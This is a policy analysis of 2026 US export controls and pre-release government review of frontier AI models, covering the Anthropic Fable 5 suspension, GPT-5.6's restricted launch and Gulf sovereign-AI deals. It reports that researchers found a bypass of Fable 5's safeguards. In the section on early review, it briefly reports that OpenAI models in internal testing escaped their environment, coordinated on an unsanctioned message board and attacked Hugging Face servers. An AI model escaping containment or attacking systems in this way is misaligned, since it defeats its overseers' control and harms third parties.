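The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict civilian products that could also serve military or intelligence purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technical information, and gives each category a code. Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Standing exceptions let some exports go ahead without an application.

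If a company in California gives a foreign employee controlled technology or source code, US law treats this as an export to the employee's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, even if nothing leaves the country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Lawful permanent US residents don't count as foreign, so an engineer with a green card may be allowed to see material that a colleague on a work visa can't see.

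Commerce can also impose a license requirement on a single company immediately, without a public rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It does not publish them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that other departments don't necessarily review the letters as they do license applications, S&P Global (2026) reported. That makes the letters fast, but few people outside Commerce can question the reasoning beforehand.

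### The 2025 attempt to control weights

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first export controls on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted advanced chips. Developers would need permission to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 computational operations (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). BIS created a new category, 4E091, for these weights.

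The controls exempted openly published weights and the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed the threshold. Withholding a model from people who could download a better one would have achieved little. Under this exemption, each stronger open model would have lifted the controls on some closed models.

The rule favored 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, but left out Israel, Singapore and some NATO members. Companies headquartered in the favored countries or the United States could send weights to most of the world without applying for a license, as long as the recipient stored them securely, but not to China, Russia or other countries under a US arms embargo. For exports that still needed a license, BIS would normally approve applications for the allies and refuse the rest, according to *BIS Lays the Groundwork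 for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn. BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies had trained on chips made with US technology, which would have covered nearly all foreign closed models. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this.

All of this concerned copies of the weights. A developer would have needed permission, or an exception, to install its model in a data center in Singapore, but a customer there could still have sent requests to a copy in Virginia.

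No company ever had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the requirements were to take effect, that it was rescinding it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Kessler told officials not to enforce it, and the bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement. More than a year later, Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) still described the control on weights as unenforced. The government therefore had no working export rule for AI models when it became worried about Fable 5.

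### Eighteen days in June 2026

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this to the House committee, saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

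At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those it employed in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

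Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours but kept its other models available. The order took effect immediately, and the company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could perhaps have blocked connections from abroad, but that would not have excluded foreign citizens in the United States.

Talks between Anthropic and the administration ended without an agreement on June 15, according to a Wired report cited in The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Bloomberg published the letter the next day. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported.

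On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the license requirement for some Mythos 5 clients. It covered organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All the organizations were American. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, probably because Mythos 5 had a short list of known clients while Fable 5 was on sale to anyone.

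On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on July 1, while Anthropic was still arranging access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones.

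Anthropic published a longer list of commitments that day. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. It would promptly tell officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publication. It also promised staff and "significant" computing power for joint research, and help developing a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic says some of this continued earlier work with the government, but it had a strong reason to accept the terms because its customers could not use its best public model at the time.

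Fable 5 came back slightly more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit after the models became available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. The judge therefore never decided whether the order was lawful.

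### How serious was the bypass?

The government's public case comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein, summarizes it. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. He says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

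Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. It argued that recalling models for such findings would stop almost all new releases by every leading developer.

Anthropic later tested the claim against other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

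Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models it used, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test. The government has published no comparable evidence. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but he did not describe this one. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account, at least about the bypass in the report. Officials may also have feared that a worse bypass would follow, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

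### Are weights, answers or remote use an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The 2018 act lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not identify the military intelligence use he had in mind, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for that risk in the models' reported hacking abilities. The order also covered Canadians, Britons and everyone else, however, which the law firm calls unprecedented.

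Weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release of technology. This is still uncertain, because the law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick named no such item. A control limited to weights would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them, not Fable 5's users.

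Some of a model's answers could be exports too. Suppose BIS controls a piece of cyberattack software, and a model tells a foreign user how to build it. Rozenshtein thinks the answer could count as controlled technology, much as an email containing the same instructions might. This theory doesn't depend on whether the user has received any part of the model, because the user receives the answer.

The theory does not easily justify a ban on all use. Most answers contain no controlled information, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the few that do. The legal case would depend on how serious the bypass was, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review also points out that Lutnick's order targeted the models and did not mention individual answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

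The order depended most on the claim that using a model remotely is an export, which was also its furthest departure from past practice. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud services as outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on its website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and Fable 5 users see only the model's replies.

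The government would most likely respond that foreigners could distill the model, which means copying some of its abilities by training another model on a huge number of its replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the machine-readable form in which companies ship programs, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a chatbot one.

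Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 fell under an exemption for widely distributed software. The government could have tried using sanctions law instead, as it already restricts some cloud services for Russia. But the main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework "plausible" on its face but doubted that remote use is an export. The Harvard Law Review's analysis, written with access to the letter, called treating remote access as a release "a considerable stretch". Both accept a control on weights but question a control on use.

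Reddie, who studies security policy at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the practical argument for the government's position. People abroad can use a model remotely even when its weights stay in the United States, and a foreign hacker who gets working attack code from a model doesn't need to own the model. This is a good reason to control remote use, but it doesn't show that Congress has done so.

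### The bill that would cover remote use

The U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over the internet or a cloud service, if the commerce secretary decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Its sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in data centers outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

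The wording is broad enough to cover models too, if they count as items under export law. It applies whenever the foreign person and the item are in different places, so read literally, it would cover a foreign student in Ohio who uses a model running in Virginia.

A version introduced in the Senate in December 2025 is much narrower. Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* describes it as covering rented computing infrastructure, items already on the control list, and users connected to countries of concern such as China. It would probably not cover an ordinary subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, because these are finished services rather than rented infrastructure.

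Neither version had become law by August 2026, when PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still showed the House version in the Senate Banking Committee. The bill weakens the case for the June order, because Congress would have little need to add remote access to the law if Commerce could already control it. The Senate sponsors said that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access. A court might still decide that the bill only clarifies an existing power.

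### What a control can withhold, and from whom

Export controls on a model's weights can stop its developer from placing a copy in a foreign data center or giving the files to foreign staff. These controls would affect governments that want their own private copies, but not people who use the model through a service.

A control on use can reach foreign users, because the developer or its cloud host can cut them off in minutes. Sorting users by nationality is harder. It is manageable for a product like Mythos, whose clients are vetted, but much harder for one sold to anyone with a payment card. Developers could check the citizenship of ordinary customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider such checks. Until developers adopt them, another sudden ban on foreign users will probably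 shut out Americans as well.

The developer's own foreign employees are the easiest group to exclude, because an employer knows their immigration status. But excluding them can defeat the purpose of the control. Rozenshtein warned that it might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about, and that over time it would make foreign experts harder to recruit. Lutnick's second letter let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. As the letter was worded, they had to wait four more days for Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

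Allies lost access along with adversaries. The European Union lost Mythos days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order did not name the older Mythos Preview, so foreign organizations that already had it could presumably keep using it. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the ban "baffling" because the same administration was willing to loosen controls on chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

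An order against one company leaves its competitors' products on sale. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and it could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded. A foreign attacker would therefore have lost only whatever Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do better than the alternatives. If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass in Amazon's report gave an attacker no advantage over using those alternatives.

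The full ban reserved nothing for Americans, because they lost the models too, but the partial release did. From June 26 to June 30, organizations on a government-approved list could use Mythos 5, while the public could buy neither it nor Fable 5. Commerce got that result without a court accepting its legal theory, because Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. Kessler told the House committee in July that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the administration's voluntary process for new models.

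## Does the US government now get new models first?

The voluntary process Kessler mentioned began with an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the export controls on Anthropic. The order invites developers to give the government their most capable models before any outside customer. By late July, OpenAI and Google had each shown officials a model before releasing it. The administration has shared the detailed rules only with selected companies, so outsiders can't tell how many other models officials have seen before release.

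### What the order asks of developers

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. The order doesn't publicly define the term any further, and the test doesn't cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, objected that the director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside check.

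A participating developer first asks whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The public gets access after those partners.

The 30-day period for government vetting ends when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have it before public release. The public could therefore wait well over a month after the government first gets access. Press accounts often leave out the partners. *Trump signs executive order* (O'Brien, 2026), for example, described vetting that lasts up to a month before public release.

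The order does not define a trusted partner. It gives only the purpose of early access, which is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company, a bank or a security firm could fit that purpose, and the order does not clearly exclude anyone.

Less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar one because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reports. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days for the review, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required one, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it.

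### A framework that only some companies have seen

On August 3 a White House official said the framework for these reviews was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the hacking test and the threshold but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

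The next day, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies that weren't invited may not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

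People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither phrase is clearly defined. This could be broader than the order, which mentions only hacking. They also said that models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

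The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, who thought this could help Chinese open-source companies. A review that delays an American closed model gives open models such as Kimi K3 more time to catch up.

Attempts to learn more have mostly failed. Several senators wrote to the administration with questions, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed its *Complaint* (2026) on September 1, asking a federal court to enforce its request for the framework's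 text, participants and legal basis.

The White House science office soon sent Protect Democracy 132 pages, but had blacked out almost everything except the involvement of two senior officials (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement, but in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

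Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking test secret, since publishing it would help developers train for it and show adversaries what the NSA worries about. That reason does not apply to how the government picks trusted partners. A Semafor columnist suggested another explanation for the secrecy, which is that the government does not really have an evaluation method yet.

### GPT-5.6's thirteen-day wait

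OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised version of this process before the framework existed. Axios reported on June 25, 2026, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, that two White House offices had asked the company to limit the model's launch to a small group approved by the government. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

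OpenAI complied the next day. It had already been previewing the model to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and now gave it to around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company told the government which partners were participating. Axios reported that the government had approved their participation, which would mean that officials had a say in choosing OpenAI's customers. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* supports Axios' account and adds that approved organizations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards.

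The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review fixed a serious danger or only delayed the release by two weeks.

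The selected companies had the model 13 days before the public. The government's lead was about six weeks, counting from the first preview. But a preview may be just a demonstration, so officials may have been able to run the model themselves for only part of that time.

Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and OpenAI wrote that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

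On July 21 Google said it had also given the government its security model 3.5 Flash Cyber before release, according to Forlini. Later models such as GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are closed and near the frontier, so the framework appears to be meant for models like these. Anthropic had also promised government testers more early access in its June settlement with the Commerce Department. Its vetted clients got Mythos 5.2 the same day the public got Fable 5.2, so the release dates show no separate period for trusted partners. They don't show whether officials had the models earlier, and the order doesn't require anyone to announce a review.

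### How the order changed voluntary testing

The US government was testing unreleased models well before the June order. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted theirs voluntarily since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI for pre-release testing, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also had Mythos Preview for pre-release testing.

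All of this was for evaluation. The June order goes further by giving the government a part in choosing a model's first customers. It also shifts authority toward agencies with their own security work. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead, and the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is among those they consult.

The public may now learn less from the tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carry out the order. But the British institute published its results for Mythos Preview, which shows that a government can test a model's hacking skills and still tell the public roughly how strong they are.

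### What stops officials from using a model they are supposed to be testing?

Officials could want early access to test what a model can do, or to use it for tasks such as defending a network or breaking into one. The order's clause on early access does not limit it to testing. It calls for "appropriate" requirements on use, confidentiality and security, which the unpublished framework presumably spells out. Another clause tells CISA to help agencies, local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get covered models where appropriate, so the administration expects some of them to use the models eventually.

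Testing a model and using it are hardest to separate when the task is hacking. An obvious way to test whether a model can find unknown flaws is to let it search real software, but this also gives the tester a list of real flaws. The NSA helps run the tests, and it also breaks into foreign networks. The order created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE, but it does not require testers to report the flaws they find to the clearinghouse. Thirty days would also be plenty of time to use a model for hacking if Senator Warner was right that Mythos broke into classified systems within hours.

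Britain's counterparts to the NSA have said they could use Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, which had the model for testing. In the United States, CAISI's testers had access, but this did not automatically extend to CISA, which could have used the model for defense.

The reported rules on storage, staff access and logs would make it riskier for an official to use a model for anything other than testing, provided that someone outside the testing team reads the logs. An office also normally needs an authority to operate before it can put its own data into a new system. But the request for nearly finished models makes such use more tempting, because they are more useful for real work than early versions.

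Some supporters of early access don't want a strict separation between reviewing models and using them. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) argues that the NSA and the Treasury should have top hacking capabilities before they spread, so they can strengthen the country's defenses. This goal is reasonable, but pursuing it turns the review period into a head start for the government. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute sees a danger in the secrecy. In the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, she says that if governments with early access were using potentially harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know".

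### Is this licensing in practice?

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not legally need a license to release GPT-5.6 and that the company described its cooperation as voluntary.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that "voluntary" means little here. He writes that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together amount to one, because the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He made the same argument in Lawfare in October (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). Some free-market critics agree. Semafor reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

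The order of events supports them. According to David Sacks, officials imposed export controls on Anthropic after it refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5. The government's request to OpenAI became public 13 days later, while Fable 5 was still off the market. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect that refusing would harm its business. A source familiar with the framework told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

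The charge that the US government now gets new models first fits a few leading developers better than the whole industry. Open models are exempt, and sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. There is also no public evidence that the framework lets officials block a release after the 30 days. They would have to persuade the developer or find another legal power, as they did in June.

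In some ways a formal license would be better for developers, because it would normally come with published criteria and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action against Anthropic the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

Many of these critics still want some kind of review. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order had the right structure but should have been mandatory. Altman conditionally approved of government testing. Conner accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

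The best argument for early review is that a developer can't reliably recall a capability after millions of people have used it, and defenders need time to fix flaws before then. But even early review may come too late. In July, models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to outside investigators cited in Protect Democracy's complaint. A review of nearly finished models might not have prevented this, because the danger arose inside the company.

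The America First Policy Institute calls this gap the "undisclosed-models loophole". It estimates that in early 2026 the leading developers' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. The government may get a new model before the public does, but by then the developer's own staff have often been using it for weeks or months. The institute suggests requiring companies to hand over their strongest models as soon as they exist, or at least to report on them regularly. Either measure would give officials a much earlier look and make clear limits on what they may do with the models more important.

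### Could officials favor a party or a company?

In Conner's hypothetical, the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. This would be hard to justify under the order, since a party committee is not obviously critical infrastructure. It would also be hard to challenge, because the administration has not published the criteria or the partners' names, and the order's final section bars anyone from enforcing its terms in court.

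How much the favored party would gain depends on the model. Early access to GPT-5.6 would have given the party 13 extra days with a general-purpose system somewhat better than the one everyone could already buy, which is unlikely to decide an election. A version with relaxed safeguards could matter more, for example if it helped a campaign break into an opponent's network. Conner does not claim anything like this has happened.

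Favoritism among companies is easier to imagine, because a developer can lose customers if officials delay its model while a rival's goes on sale. The administration had already fought Anthropic over its military contract, and in June treated it more harshly than OpenAI. One innocent explanation is that Anthropic's models were already on the market when researchers reported a way around their safeguards, while OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6. OpenAI also had to wait, and the public got Fable 5 back eight days before getting GPT-5.6.

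Some companies have already had a smaller advantage. Three leading developers commented on the draft rules, and a larger group heard the final version, while their uninvited competitors had to rely on press leaks. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics worry Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Some customers could also get a head start, as the security firms in Project Glasswing did, except that rivals may not know who the trusted partners are.

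The government could address much of this concern by naming each model's trusted partners once the model is on general sale. By then a list would reveal less to attackers, and outsiders could check whether the partners were mostly hospitals and utilities or companies with White House connections.

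## What does a country get from a sovereign AI deal?

US agencies can ask to see a new American model before it goes on sale. Most other governments depend on what American companies will sell them and on what the US government lets those companies export. Some have tried to make that supply more secure through sovereign AI deals. The published terms of these deals mostly provide for a steady supply of products that others can buy too. No country is known to have received a model through these deals that is stronger than those available to the public.

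### Seven products sold under one name

Officials and companies use "sovereign AI" to mean at least seven different things. The table ranks them by how much control they give the state, from least to most, based mainly on what would still work immediately after the supplier or its government cut the country off.

| What the state gets | What it controls | What the supplier can still do | What the supplier's government can still do |
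|---|---|---|---|
| 1. National subscriptions | Who gets an account, at most | Close accounts, change the model or raise the price | Order the supplier to cut off foreign users |
| 2. A version tuned to the national language | Any training data it supplied | Withdraw the version or let it age | The same |
| 3. Data kept under local law | Where records are stored and some rules on who sees them | End the service | Order a cutoff, or demand records from a company under its jurisdiction |
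| 4. Guaranteed computing capacity | A contractual claim on someone's machines | Break the contract and pay damages | Block new chips, or the models that run on them |
| 5. A data center on its soil | Land, power and physical access, plus the machines if it owns them | Withdraw its models and staff | Block new chips, spare parts and models |
| 6. A stand-alone copy on a government network | A model that runs without any outside connection | Withhold updates and support | Ban updates and support |
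| 7. Possession of the weights | The ability to run, copy and retrain the model | Withhold later models | Block later models and the chips to run them |

The first three can stop within hours, because the model runs on the supplier's machines and the state has only an account. With computing capacity and a data center, the state still has somewhere to run another model, provided it has one and the machines' owner cooperates. A foreign company's data center gives the host country jobs, tax revenue and legal authority over the site, but the host may have no right to use the machines inside.

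Only the last two leave the state with the original model. They differ because a supplier can install a stand-alone copy in a form that the customer can use but can't inspect or duplicate. A state that has the weights in usable form can move them to other machines and fine-tune them, even to remove refusals.

The products also depend on each other. Weights are of little use without enough chips to run them, and a data center is a waste of money without a good model. None of the seven products guarantees a strong model. A government could run its own copy of a model on its own machines and still be using one that is a year behind what anyone can get with a $20 subscription.

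### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the largest and best-documented deal. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a campus of data centers that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. The UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president, controls the company.

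A week later OpenAI announced that it would take part in the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It was the first deal under OpenAI for Countries, a program that offers to help governments build what OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". By that description, this kind of sovereignty is limited, since the U.S. government has a part in it from the start. OpenAI wanted ten such partnerships in the program's initial phase.

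The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centers in the United States. Investment therefore goes in both directions, and some of it pays for American capacity that the UAE will not control.

The deal includes ChatGPT access for the Emirati public, but accounts differ on how much. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the country would secure ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for its entire population. OpenAI promised only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". At $20 a month, subscriptions for roughly 11 million people would cost about $2.6 billion a year at list price. OpenAI's wording would also fit something much cheaper, and it is the safer guide to what the company committed to. Even if residents do get ChatGPT Plus, people in most countries can already buy it.

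The computing capacity is a more substantial benefit, although OpenAI did not say how much of it the Emirati government may use. Oracle chairman Larry Ellison has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. OpenAI noted that up to half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the site. G42's chief executive has presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Some of the capacity will probably serve foreign customers, so the campus would be partly a national utility and partly an investment.

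Under the published terms, the UAE gets a large, nearby supply of computing power and ordinary OpenAI products. In its announcement, OpenAI does not promise a special model, early access, fewer refusals or possession of model weights. The extra computing power could still give the UAE a practical advantage if chips are scarce elsewhere.

Most of this is still a plan. The first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the first phase and 4% of the whole campus, were due in 2026. In late October, EconoTimes reported that they were still expected that year.

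War has also changed the design. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

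The same story reports that the $30 billion first phase should go ahead with added protection, while the other 4 gigawatts will probably be spread around the country. Officials are considering air defenses, underground halls and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. The usual argument for a data center at home is that it reduces dependence on foreign courts and cables, but the attacks show that it also puts the machines within reach of the country's enemies.

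### How US controls shape the Gulf deals

The UAE does not make advanced AI chips, and the US government decides who may import Nvidia's. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to the chips and other American technology. Washington then relaxed its controls in stages.

The first licenses went to American companies such as Oracle. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for these customers to use in UAE projects. At that stage, the UAE was getting data centers on its soil, but foreign companies owned the most valuable contents.

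In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce then allowed two local AI companies, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Owning the chips gave them more control than renting time on Oracle's would have, but both had to meet security and reporting requirements, and the department said it would keep monitoring them.

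In July 2026 the department dropped the license requirement for the Emirati government and approved companies. These companies include G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE became the first Arab state in the A:5 export group, which consists mostly of close US allies (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*).

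The department gave mainly foreign-policy reasons for the change. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's "key role" in the American operation that began in February, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Access granted because of a political relationship can be reduced if that relationship worsens.

The rule includes a sentence promising favorable review of applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company tied to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The UAE had also just helped the United States in a war, so the timing doesn't prove that the investment secured the favorable treatment. But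 a foreign government negotiating its own deal could reasonably wonder which contribution had mattered.

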